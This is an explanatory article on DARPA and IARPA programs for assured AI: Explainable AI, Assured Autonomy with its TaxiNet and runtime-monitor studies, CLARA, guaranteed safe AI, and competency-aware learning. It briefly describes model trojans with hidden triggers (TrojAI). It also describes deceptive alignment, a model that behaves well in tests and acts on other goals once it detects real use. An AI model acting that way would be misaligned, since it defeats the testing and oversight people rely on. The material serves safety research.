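# DARPA and IARPA programs on assured and value-aligned AI after Explainable AI

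## What Explainable AI left unsolved and how these programs work

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is a research agency of the United States Department of Defense. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does similar work for the country's intelligence agencies. Both run programs, in which they pay companies, universities and laboratories to work on a stated problem for a few years. Since 2017, several programs have addressed the problem that an AI system that learns from data can perform very well in tests, yet nobody can confidently predict what it will do in a situation its builders never tried. Researchers in these programs study whether such a system is safe, whether it can estimate its own chance of success, whether somebody has tampered with it, and whether its decisions match those of people its users trust. The programs came during or after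 DARPA's Explainable AI program (2017 to 2021), which tried to give users reasons for an AI system's decisions.

### Basic concepts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its values from those of the layer before. To train the network, a computer runs it on examples, measures the error in the output, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of worked examples. The program being trained, called an agent, acts in a game or simulation, and training makes the actions that earn reward more likely. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word.

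No programmer writes the rules that come out of this process, and reading them off the parameters is hard. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, illustrate the trouble with a formula for the rent of an apartment:

rent = 2.1 × area + 0.6 × bedrooms + 500

Anyone can see that the rent goes up with the area. Now put two intermediate quantities between the inputs and the answer:

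z₁ = 0.4 × area + 0.8 × bedrooms − 232
z₂ = 1.4 × area + 2.8 × bedrooms − 500
rent = 0.2 × z₁ − 0.4 × z₂ − 125

Few readers will notice that a larger apartment is cheaper in this second version, because seeing this requires multiplying through. Each unit of area changes the rent by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 1.4 = −0.48. A deep network can have millions of such intermediate quantities, and because it has nonlinear steps between its layers, multiplying through no longer yields a simple formula.

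Interpretability research seeks to understand how a trained model arrives at its outputs, often by studying its internal workings. An explanation, as DARPA used the word, is something a user of the system can follow. A model can offer such an explanation without its workings being understood, and the reverse is also possible. Matt Turek, then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, discussed this in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. His interviewer, Gregory Allen, remarked that a language model will readily produce an explanation, but that it often has nothing to do with what caused the answer. Turek agreed, and distinguished the ability to look inside the model from the ability to give an end user a reason.

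Assurance is confidence, justified by proof, testing or monitoring, that a system will behave as specified. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values it is meant to serve. A system can meet its specification and still be misaligned if the specification leaves out something that matters.

### Explainable AI, 2017 to 2021

DARPA launched Explainable AI in May 2017 under the program manager David Gunning. *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes an apparent trade-off: the most accurate learning methods, deep neural networks, tend to be the least explainable, while methods that people can follow, such as decision trees, tend to be less accurate. The paper calls its own graph of this trade-off "notional". The program pursued three strategies to address this trade-off. Some teams changed deep networks so that they would learn features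 a person can recognize. Others used models with a readable structure. Still others treated the finished model as a black box and experimented with its inputs and outputs to fit a simpler model that approximates it.

Eleven teams built such systems for intelligence analysts sifting recommendations from a large collection of images and video, and for operators directing autonomous vehicles. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha held that no automatic measure of explainability was adequate, because the quality of an explanation depends on its effect on a person. The program therefore relied on experiments with human subjects, which measured users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system (whether they could predict what it would do), their performance on a task, and whether they trusted the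 system when they should.

By July 2021 these studies had involved some 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of them unsupervised. Turek's slides from that month, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, list the program's findings. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of reading them could also make users perform worse. Letting users change the system's behavior by giving it advice raised their trust well above what explanations alone achieved.

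One example of success is the final study by Druce and colleagues, a team led by Charles River Analytics. Participants played a small combat scenario in the video game StarCraft II and could hand half their soldiers to an AI helper. The researchers had rigged the helper to fail in about a third of the attack waves, under conditions such as an enemy in the bottom left of the map together with an odd number of surviving soldiers. After seeing explanations of the helper's actions, participants predicted its failures better and scored higher. Some even moved their own soldiers to lure enemies out of the region that triggered the failure. Without explanations, participants did not improve significantly. Misconceptions about the AI could persist even with explanations, as some participants understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail that way.

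This is evidence that explanations can help a team of one person and one machine, at least in a game simple enough to explain in about an hour. The researchers had earlier tried a more complex scenario and concluded that nobody could explain the AI's behavior to a layperson in that time. In the wider field too, researchers still describe and measure the technical quality of explanations in different ways, as Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow pointed out at a 2025 seminar recorded in Dagstuhl's *Explainability in Focus*.

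### What an explanation does not establish

All of Turek's lessons are about the user, which follows from the program's design. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), an outside survey, had already described the work as largely finding the reasons for specific decisions after the fact. But a user can understand a decision and still lack grounds for relying on the system that made it. In one case from Turek's slides, a team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists example images to explain how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition.

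Druce and colleagues trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. It dodged so well that they expected to find simple explanations for its moves, such as that it turned west to avoid an enemy and would otherwise have gone straight. But the explanations made no sense, however long they debugged the software. They then altered the game by removing enemies, marking parts of the board as already visited, or moving the player. These changes made the game no harder, and sometimes easier, yet the score collapsed every time. The agent had memorized good moves for the positions it usually met and had no general rule to explain. The search for explanations uncovered this weakness only because the researchers went on to test the agent under changed conditions. A user in the middle of a task needs the system itself to report when it is outside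 its experience, and DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning program set out to build that ability.

Tampering is harder to see because attackers want the system to look normal. An attacker can train a model to give correct answers except when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Engineers call this hidden behavior a trojan or backdoor. Explaining the model's ordinary decisions won't reveal the trojan, because the trigger is absent. Explanation tools can still help a person search for triggers. Turek reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had built a tool that generates altered images, from which a person picks out possible triggers and tests them. Turek also reported that, as of September 2020, a person using this tool outperformed automated detectors. The work was a collaboration with IARPA's TrojAI program, which seeks software that can detect trojans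 in a finished model before deployment.

An explanation covers one decision, or at best a pattern of decisions, whereas a claim that a vehicle is safe covers every situation it may meet, and there are too many to test. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017) cites an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that road testing of autonomous vehicles would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and 6 billion dollars. Neema's program, also called Assured Autonomy, instead sought mathematical guarantees and monitoring during operation.

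Explainable AI also left open how to evaluate decisions on which experts disagree. Suppose a medic can treat only one of two badly wounded patients, and an algorithm picks the one with the better chance of survival and gives that as the reason. The explanation may be accurate, but another competent medic might still reject the choice, and there is no agreed correct answer to check it against. In the second half of the same slides, Turek asked, "How do you evaluate decision-making when there is no right answer?" He proposed comparing the algorithm's decisions with the spread of decisions that trusted people make. This idea became In the Moment, DARPA's program on aligning algorithms with trusted human decision-makers.

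Explainable AI had already recognized some of these issues. DARPA's definition required an explainable system to describe its strengths and weaknesses and to convey how it would behave in the future. The later programs took up such demands separately, so each could devise a test for its own.

### How a program runs

The government created DARPA in 1958 in response to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, and DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024) still gives its mission as preventing technological surprise. Ideas for programs come mostly from DARPA's program managers, who are hired for limited terms. Turek told CSIS that this turnover is deliberate. A manager may want to build something soldiers can use quickly, or to create a research community for a problem that industry has little reason to study. As an example of how military and commercial needs differ, Turek said that commercial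 developers can choose where to use AI, while an adversary may take that choice away from the military.

Once the agency approves a program, it publishes a solicitation and invites possible bidders to a proposers' day. The agenda of DARPA's *Proposers Day* (2016) for Explainable AI lists the usual parts of a program: the problem, challenge tasks, evaluation method, technical areas, schedule and milestones, and deliverables. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the solicitation, said the agency expected to make several awards, using contracts and similar agreements but not grants. Several teams therefore work on the same problem in parallel, and the agency can compare them.

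The research is divided into technical areas, and the companies and universities contracted to do it, called performers, normally bid for one or more of them. The research then proceeds in phases. Each phase commonly has numerical targets, and the later ones commonly involve harder problems. Explainable AI had one phase of 18 months and another of 30. The plan for In the Moment was 24 months on treating casualties in a small unit, followed by 18 months on mass-casualty events.

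A separate evaluation team designs the tests and scores the performers, so that performers don't grade their own work. IARPA's *TrojAI* lists four lead performers, including the research institute SRI International, and four testing partners, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory. Performers submit their detectors for repeated rounds of testing, and the results appear on a public leaderboard. The separation was less complete in Explainable AI. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator, but according to Gunning and Aha, its role in the first phase was to prepare a framework within which the developer teams chose their own test problems and ran their own experiments. Results from such a phase deserve less weight than scores on tests that the performers did not choose.

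The last step is transition, in which the agency hands the results to someone who will use them. The recipient may be a military office or a company that turns the research into a product, and sometimes the agency releases the software to the public. For Explainable AI, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* promised a library of reusable software modules, which went online as a toolkit. Turek stressed that DARPA typically works very early in the research pipeline. A program's completion is therefore no evidence that anyone in the field relies on its results.

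### The programs in order

Explainable AI ran from 2017 to 2021, according to the website of the XAITK toolkit. For the later programs, the most reliable dates are often those of the announcement or solicitation.

| Program | Agency | Dates | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | DARPA | 2017 to 2021 | Can a system give its user understandable reasons for what it does? |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | Announced August 2017 | Can anyone guarantee the safety of a machine that learns? |
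| Competency-Aware Machine Learning | DARPA | Announced 2019; now complete | Can a system estimate and report how likely it is to succeed? |
| TrojAI | IARPA | Solicitation May 2019; final report published | Does a finished model contain a hidden backdoor? |
| In the Moment | DARPA | Announced March 2022; planned for 3.5 years | Does an algorithm decide as a trusted expert would? |
| ASIMOV | DARPA | Launched 2024 | How ethically difficult is a given military task for an autonomous system? |

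A further program, AI Forge, comes at the subject from computer security and asks for interpretability research.

These programs are only loosely successors of Explainable AI, though people sometimes call them that. DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy on 16 August 2017, three months after work on Explainable AI had begun and more than a year before its first formal evaluations, so Assured Autonomy cannot have been a response to their findings. The two programs ran side by side, and Bill Scherlis still listed both among the programs of DARPA's Information Innovation Office in 2020. TrojAI belongs to a different agency, IARPA.

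In the Moment has the best claim to be the successor to Explainable AI, because Matt Turek managed both programs. Gunning created Explainable AI, and Turek told CSIS that he ran it for its last couple of years. His official biography, DARPA's *Matt Turek*, also lists it among the programs he managed. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) names him as program manager of In the Moment. He became deputy director of his office in May 2022, two months after that announcement.

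## Assured Autonomy: safety guarantees for machines that learn

Assured Autonomy was a DARPA program on the safety of physical machines, such as aircraft, trucks and underwater vehicles, in which at least one part learns from data. Engineers call such a part a learning-enabled component. It is usually a neural network, and it might recognize obstacles in camera images or choose a steering angle. The program manager, Sandeep Neema, planned three phases between 2018 and 2022.

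### Why existing certification fails

Developers of aircraft software follow the DO-178C standard. They write down what the software must do, derive tests from these requirements, and check whether the tests have run every part of the program. If some code never ran, either a test is missing or the code does something that nobody asked for. Developers must also be able to trace each piece of code to a requirement. Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the aim is software that implements its requirements "and nothing else". Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, served on the committee that developed the standard.

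Neither requirements tracing nor code coverage works on a neural network. Tracing fails because no layer or parameter corresponds to a requirement. Coverage fails because the network's code consists of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, and the computer executes nearly all of it for every input. A single test image can therefore achieve complete coverage without showing whether the network will handle the next image correctly. Cofer (2023) points out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that coverage also can't show that the training data left out an important situation. Some researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead of executed lines of code, but Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, cite later work that found this measure insufficient too.

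Trying every input is impossible. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a small color image of 256 by 256 pixels. Each pixel can take 16,777,216 colors, so the number of possible images is 16,777,216 to the power of 65,536, which has more than 470,000 digits.

Neema also pointed out that existing methods assume a system stops learning once it enters service. He proposed "continual assurance," in which engineers make a provisional safety case at design time and software monitors and updates it in operation as the system and its surroundings change. Much of the evidence becomes conditional. For example, engineers might prove that a boat avoids collisions as long as its camera can detect other ships 500 meters away. This condition fails in fog, so the boat needs a way to detect the failure and stop relying on the proof.

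Neema divided the research into design tools, monitors and methods of arguing for safety, and paid a fourth group of teams to supply vehicles and test problems. He gave example targets for the final phase: systems with four to six learning components, monitors that use at most 10 percent of the machine's resources, and a thousandth of the 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials he estimated were needed at the time. He asked bidders to propose their own measures.

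### Bounding every output of a network

A test shows what a network does for one input. Reachability analysis instead calculates a range that is certain to contain the output for every input in a chosen set. Take a tiny network with one input x, two intermediate units and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 1)
y = h₁ − h₂

If x lies anywhere between 1 and 3, then h₁ lies between 1 and 3, and h₂ between 0 and 2. The output y can't be less than 1 − 2 = −1 or more than 3 − 0 = 3. If safety requires y to stay below 4, this calculation proves that it does for all of the infinitely many values of x between 1 and 3.

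If safety requires y to stay below 2, the same calculation cannot prove that it does, even though y = x − (x − 1) = 1 for every x in this range. The calculation does not account for h₁ and h₂ rising together. A verifier can recover the lost precision by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether each unit outputs zero or a positive number. Two units give up to 4 combinations and n units give up to 2ⁿ, so exact analysis soon requires a great deal of computation. Practical tools are designed to rule out most combinations without examining them.

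For a moving vehicle, the engineers also feed the range of outputs into a mathematical model of the vehicle's motion, which gives a range of positions a moment later. They repeat this for as many moments as they need. If none of these ranges touches the edge of the runway, the vehicle stays on the runway, provided the model of its motion is right. Any overestimate in the ranges tends to grow with each repetition.

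In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*, one of the program's projects, Vanderbilt University researchers used reachability analysis and also tried to prove that small disturbances to an input can't change a network's classification. They wanted such tools to handle VGG-16, an image-recognition network, in less than 60 minutes at design time.

Two groups applied formal verification to Boeing's networks. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues studied two Boeing systems with a verifier called Venus, which either establishes conditions for safe operation or produces a counterexample. They concluded that formal verification could be applied to the settings they considered. Cong Liu, Cofer and Denis Osipychev used a similar tool, Marabou, on a network that plans how one aircraft should avoid another.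 They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away when both fly in the same direction less than 2,750 meters apart. They also found an unintended behavior that a sample of test flights might have missed: the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

Networks that take camera images are much harder to assure than the collision-avoidance network, which works from the positions and motion of two aircraft. Cofer judged in 2023 that engineers could meet the strictest requirements only for networks with a small number of well-defined numerical inputs, and that vision networks were too large and their requirements too hard to state. The difficulty of stating requirements would remain even with unlimited computing power. An engineer can specify that a distance lies between 0 and 2,750 meters, but nobody knows how to express the set of all images that show a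 runway as limits on pixel values.

### Searching for failures: the taxiing study

Where engineers can't describe the inputs mathematically, they can still look for failures in a simulator. Researchers from Berkeley, Boeing and other institutions examined TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway, in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020). A neural network uses each picture from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centerline and at what angle it is pointing. A hand-written controller then turns these estimates into a steering command.

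Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Since many tests began with the aircraft up to 8 meters away, the researchers gave it 10 seconds to get there. They wrote the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time:

◇[0,10] □ (distance from centerline ≤ 1.5)

The diamond means "at some moment within 10 seconds", and the square means "from then on". Their tool, VerifAI, also calculates how close a run came to breaking the requirement, or how badly it broke it. It can use this number to focus new tests on conditions where earlier runs went badly.

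The Boeing team did not reveal which images it had used for training, so the Berkeley team had no hints about the network's weak points. Berkeley varied the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its direction, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. In each test, the flight simulator X-Plane produced the camera images and TaxiNet steered for 30 seconds. Over more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55 percent of the time, and in 9.1 percent of runs it left the runway.

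The researchers plotted results against each condition and found that TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off about 1,450 meters down the runway, where a second runway crosses and hides the painted lines. Performance fluctuated on bright, cloudless afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture, and the fluctuations disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. When they repeated the failed tests with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the controller met the requirement every time, so the network's estimates had caused all of the failures.

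They then retrained the network on new simulated images, using the same number of images and the same training settings as before.

| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set from Boeing | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Conditions spread evenly over the range | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

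Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The last version rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several meters there. On the rest of the runway, it did worse than the previous two versions. Fremont and colleagues call a 14 percent failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy.

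The study does not prove that TaxiNet is safe, despite the words "formal analysis" in its title. The requirement and the description of the test conditions are formal, but the evidence is a sample of simulated runs. Even if all of 4,000 random runs had succeeded, the researchers could only have inferred a failure rate below roughly 1 in 1,300, and only for conditions like those in the simulator. The study succeeded mainly in diagnosis, because the researchers found causes that an engineer can understand and act on, and they checked the shadow explanation with an experiment.

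### Monitoring with conformal prediction

Even a well-tested vehicle will meet conditions in service that its designers did not account for. Vanderbilt University therefore developed monitors that estimate whether a network's current input resembles its training data. The monitors rely largely on a statistical method called inductive conformal prediction.

Before deployment, the engineers set aside examples that they did not use for training, say 1,000. They choose a formula that scores how strange an example looks, such as its distance from the most similar training examples, and they store the 1,000 scores. In operation, the monitor scores each new input in the same way and counts how many stored scores are at least as high. It then calculates

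p = (stored scores at least as high + 1) / (all stored scores + 1)

If 4 of the 1,000 stored scores are at least as high as the new one, p = 5/1001, or about 0.005. That is below an alarm threshold of 0.01, so the alarm sounds. If 300 are at least as high, p = 301/1001, or about 0.3, and there is no alarm.

The added 1 counts the new input itself. If that input comes from the same source as the stored examples, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 scores. Such an input therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of getting a p of 0.01 or less. This holds for any scoring formula and any kind of data, which is unusual for a claim about neural networks.

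But the guarantee limits only false alarms. If the engineers choose a poor scoring formula, an image unlike anything in training can still get an ordinary score, and the monitor will miss it. Even with the guarantee, a camera that takes 10 pictures a second would set off a false alarm every 10 seconds on average, so a usable monitor has to combine the results of several pictures. Consecutive pictures resemble each other, so the engineers can't simply treat them as independent. Vanderbilt University listed low rates of both missed problems and false alarms as measures of the project's success. Detecting an unfamiliar input is also different from estimating the chance that a task will succeed, which Competency-Aware Machine Learning addressed.

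### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm helps only if something safe can take over. Collins Aerospace used a design in which the neural network steers under normal conditions. When a monitor detects trouble, a simpler function that engineers can verify by traditional means takes over. The network may still make errors, but they should no longer endanger the vehicle.

Cofer classifies monitors by whether they check the network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs, or the state of the whole vehicle. Conformal prediction is usually used to check inputs. A monitor of the vehicle's state, such as its position on the runway, does not depend on an explanation of why the network fails, because it responds the same way whether a shadow, a programming error or sabotage caused the bad steering.

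For the taxiing aircraft, Collins estimated the distance from the centerline in three other ways, using GPS, conventional line detection in camera images, and measurements of the aircraft's acceleration. If two such methods each miss one hazard in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard only once in a million. Independence is an assumption, but GPS and cameras tend to fail for different reasons. The software selected the estimate with the highest confidence, predicted where the aircraft would come to rest, and commanded it to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover without halting the aircraft, since repeated stops on a runway are also hazardous.

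To test the design, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and maintained safety, but he gives no failure rates. The engineers also wrote formal specifications for the software that selects a monitor and chooses among the three orders, and generated that software together with a proof that it meets the specifications. The proof does not cover whether the GPS reading or the detected line is correct.

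The approach depends on monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network, and Cofer cautions that engineers may be unable to build them. Taxiing is a favorable case because the aircraft can nearly always stop safely, but it has no equivalent safe response in flight. In a later Collins and Boeing test on collision avoidance, the backup was a second route planner, and the monitor had to predict the paths of both aircraft and assess which plan kept them apart.

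### The assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe. It starts with a claim such as "the aircraft will not leave the runway", breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. Collins engineers built one for the taxiing aircraft with a tool called Resolute. Their argument for the overall design relied on the variety of the monitors, the proof of the switching software, and the actions taken in an emergency.

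Neema wanted such arguments to change during operation. If the aircraft loses its GPS signal, for example, the claims that depend on GPS lose their support, and software should recalculate confidence in the whole argument. He suggested that an argument might contain 10 pieces of conditional evidence in the first phase and 1,000 in the last. The method makes assumptions visible, but a proof in one branch of the argument does not strengthen a weak test result in another.

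DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes demonstrations on three real vehicles at the end of the first phase. A small aircraft detected and went around an obstacle while taxiing, and stopped when somebody obscured its camera. On a military off-road vehicle, HRL Laboratories used a verified method to separate ground from obstacles in laser measurements. An underwater vehicle inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map. DARPA wrote that the aircraft tools were "provably enhancing system safety", but did not include the number of trials or failure rates in the announcement. Neema said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technologies.

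### CLARA: building the proof into the learning system

In Assured Autonomy, much of the engineering is outside the neural network. A more recent DARPA program, *CLARA* (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), targets the network itself. DARPA invited proposals on 10 February 2026, due by 17 April. CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from written rules by explicit steps and can therefore produce those steps as a proof. An earlier DARPA program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, sought to deeply integrate symbolic reasoning with machine learning.

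According to DARPA, the dominant approach in industry is to take a large language model or similar system and add specialized reasoning tools afterwards, which gives only weak assurance. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that such a design will often look like a learning model that sends requests to an external reasoning system. Suppose a language model plans deliveries and sends a route to a separate program to be checked. The program may prove that the route obeys every rule it received, but no proof covers the model's choice of which rules to send or what it does with the answer.

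CLARA aims to make the reasoning part of both the training and the operation of the model. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) gives the example of an existing system, DeepProbLog, using a neural network to read handwritten digits and probabilistic rules to reason about them. During training, the error in the final answer passes back through the rules and adjusts the network, so both parts learn together. Language models are also eligible components because the program accepts the type of neural network they run on.

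Speed is a serious obstacle. To reason fully about 600 statements that may each be true or false, software would have to store a probability for each of the 2⁶⁰⁰ (more than 10¹⁸⁰) combinations. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of 10, it needs only 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 probabilities. When a prospective bidder asked what happens if nobody knows the groups in advance, DARPA replied that learning such structure was one of the program's technical challenges.

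Another question concerned the probabilities themselves. Grosof gives the example of a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. Software can prove that it applied this rule correctly, but a neural network still has to recognize the bus, and its stated probability may be wrong. DARPA answered that it wanted conclusions to come with information about their reliability, such as upper and lower limits on a probability. Such output would be useful, but DARPA's answer does not explain how a team would obtain limits that hold in an unfamiliar scene.

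The plan allows 15 months for the first phase and 9 for the second, with at most 2 million dollars per award. Teams must produce fully verifiable answers with an error rate no higher than that of the best existing systems. In the first phase, the time needed to reach an answer may grow only moderately with the size of the problem, and in the second phase the same limit applies to training time. Each team proposes its own main task and benchmarks, which an independent evaluator checks. The evaluator also designs the scenarios for two joint exercises, which should be harder to tailor a system to than the teams' own tasks and benchmarks.

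The criticism of tacked-on reasoning is plausible, but Grosof's evidence is not enough to confirm it. He reports that a 2015 trial of rule-based software for a banking regulation was about 1,000 times faster than existing practice and had about 100 times fewer false alarms, but existing practice was essentially manual. A better test would compare a CLARA system with a language model with reasoning tools on the same task. The program's reliability target does call for beating traditionally built systems.

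### Guaranteed safe AI

All of these methods need a written statement of what counts as safe and a description of the surroundings in which the system must be safe. Alignment requires both in settings much more open than a runway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to provide them even for very capable AI. Its co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Sanjit Seshia, who also worked on the taxiing study.

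"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe system as having three parts besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least gives a trustworthy upper limit on the probability that it fails to. It may sometimes be enough to check each output before anyone acts on it, without proving anything about the network itself, which remains as opaque as before.

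The main argument for the proposal is that testing can't rule out deceptive alignment, a hypothesized case in which a model behaves well in tests but has other goals that it would act on later. Such a model could change its behavior in response to any detectable difference between a test and real use. A proof that covers every possible input also covers the inputs that would trigger this change. Conformal prediction would offer little protection, since the model may misbehave on inputs that look ordinary.

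Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to 10 and require at least level 8, where one knows how much of the space of possibilities is still unchecked. The random simulations of TaxiNet would rank at about level 3, and the search that learned from earlier failures at about level 4. The check of the collision-avoidance network would count as level 9, though only for individual properties of one network.

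One objection is that nobody can write the specification. Boeing could state its requirement for taxiing in one line, but nobody can do the same for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the listener, and people disagree about what harm is. An easily measured substitute may work in ordinary cases but fail when a capable system optimizes for it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede these difficulties, but reply that most approaches to AI safety must formalize a goal somewhere, and that AI systems can help draft and criticize specifications. They also note that a requirement for a whole system is sometimes easier to state than one for its parts. TaxiNet supports this point, because "within 1.5 meters" makes sense even though nobody can define a correct reading of every camera image. Their first reply is weaker, because a human tester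 can notice a harm that nobody thought to write down, whereas a verifier checks only what is in the specification.

Critics can also object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the proof can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error probability of 1 in 1,000 per step, this gives about 90 percent over 100 steps, but only 37 percent over 1,000. The value of ε must itself come from observation, so the guarantee still depends partly on the kind of evidence proof was supposed to improve on.

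They add that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. The inference is reasonable, but an accurate model inside an AI may be no easier for people to inspect than the AI itself. Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. That is true, but some methods require more assumptions than others. The monitors on Boeing's aircraft needed reliable position data and a stopping distance, while a proof that an AI giving economic advice will do no harm would need a model of the economy.

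People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list a set of possible human actions instead of predicting what a person will do. The proof must then hold for every action in the set. The larger the set, the less the AI is allowed to do. For example, a car that had to be safe whatever nearby pedestrians did might never be allowed to move.

Scale is the remaining difficulty. Ellis and colleagues observe that many formal methods struggle with large systems because they search exhaustively, and that a guarantee for one environment may not carry over to another. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of the proof writing. People would not have to trust or even understand that AI, because a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm a finished proof. AI could greatly reduce the labor, but it would not shorten a proof that must treat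 an exponential number of cases separately. In 2026, DARPA still named the tension between expressive logic and computing time as one of CLARA's two main technical challenges.

The proposal is most convincing for narrow devices. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. In both cases, engineers can state the requirement without defining harm, and they need to model the device but not its users.

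## Competency-Aware Machine Learning: systems that report their own limits

Competency-Aware Machine Learning was a DARPA program on systems that estimate how well they will perform a task under present conditions and report that estimate to a person. Assured Autonomy's proofs establish whether a system has a stated property, but somebody choosing a vehicle for a rainy night also wants to know how likely it is to complete the trip. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) points out that explanation methods usually assume a system can do its task, whereas competency assessment is used to decide whether to give it the task at all.

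### Aims and contracts

DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* announced the program on 31 January 2019. Program manager Jiangying Zhou gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars at night in the rain. The first car can tell a person from an object with 90 percent accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The second is 99 percent accurate but has done the task fewer than 100 times.

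Zhou left the choice to the rider. If the second car had made one error in 100 independent trials, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 95 percent, which is still better than the first car's. But if all the trials took place on one street in one night, they would be poor evidence of its accuracy on other streets. A useful report therefore has to describe the conditions of the system's trials as well as give their number.

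The solicitation followed on 19 February. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019), DARPA planned three years of research and one year of demonstrations, divided into four technical areas. DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* describes them:

- **Experience:** the system keeps a memory of the conditions it has met, including conditions that nobody listed in advance.
- **Strategies:** it groups its own behavior into general patterns and finds out what each depends on. An example is the rule "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly."
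- **Competency statements:** it combines the two to describe its strategy and expected performance in words a person can understand.
- **Demonstrations:** the teams try the results on military platforms.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* reported contracts totaling $20.9 million for SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems. UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* (2020) announced another project with Charles River Analytics and UMass Amherst on robots that model the competency of their own perception.

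### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A system can't rely on its past success rate if conditions have changed, so it needs a way to notice the change. The conformal monitors in Assured Autonomy compare a new input with stored examples. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) instead compares a robot's observations with its predictions, using the surprise index, which is the total probability of all events less likely than the one that occurred.

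Suppose a robot predicts how many craters it will see at the next step:

| Craters in view | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

If the robot sees one crater, the less likely events are two, three and four craters, and the index is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.10. If it sees three, the only less likely event is four craters, so the index is 0.01. Conlon and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05, so seeing three craters makes the robot reassess its chances. A false alarm uses only computing time, because the robot recalculates and carries on.

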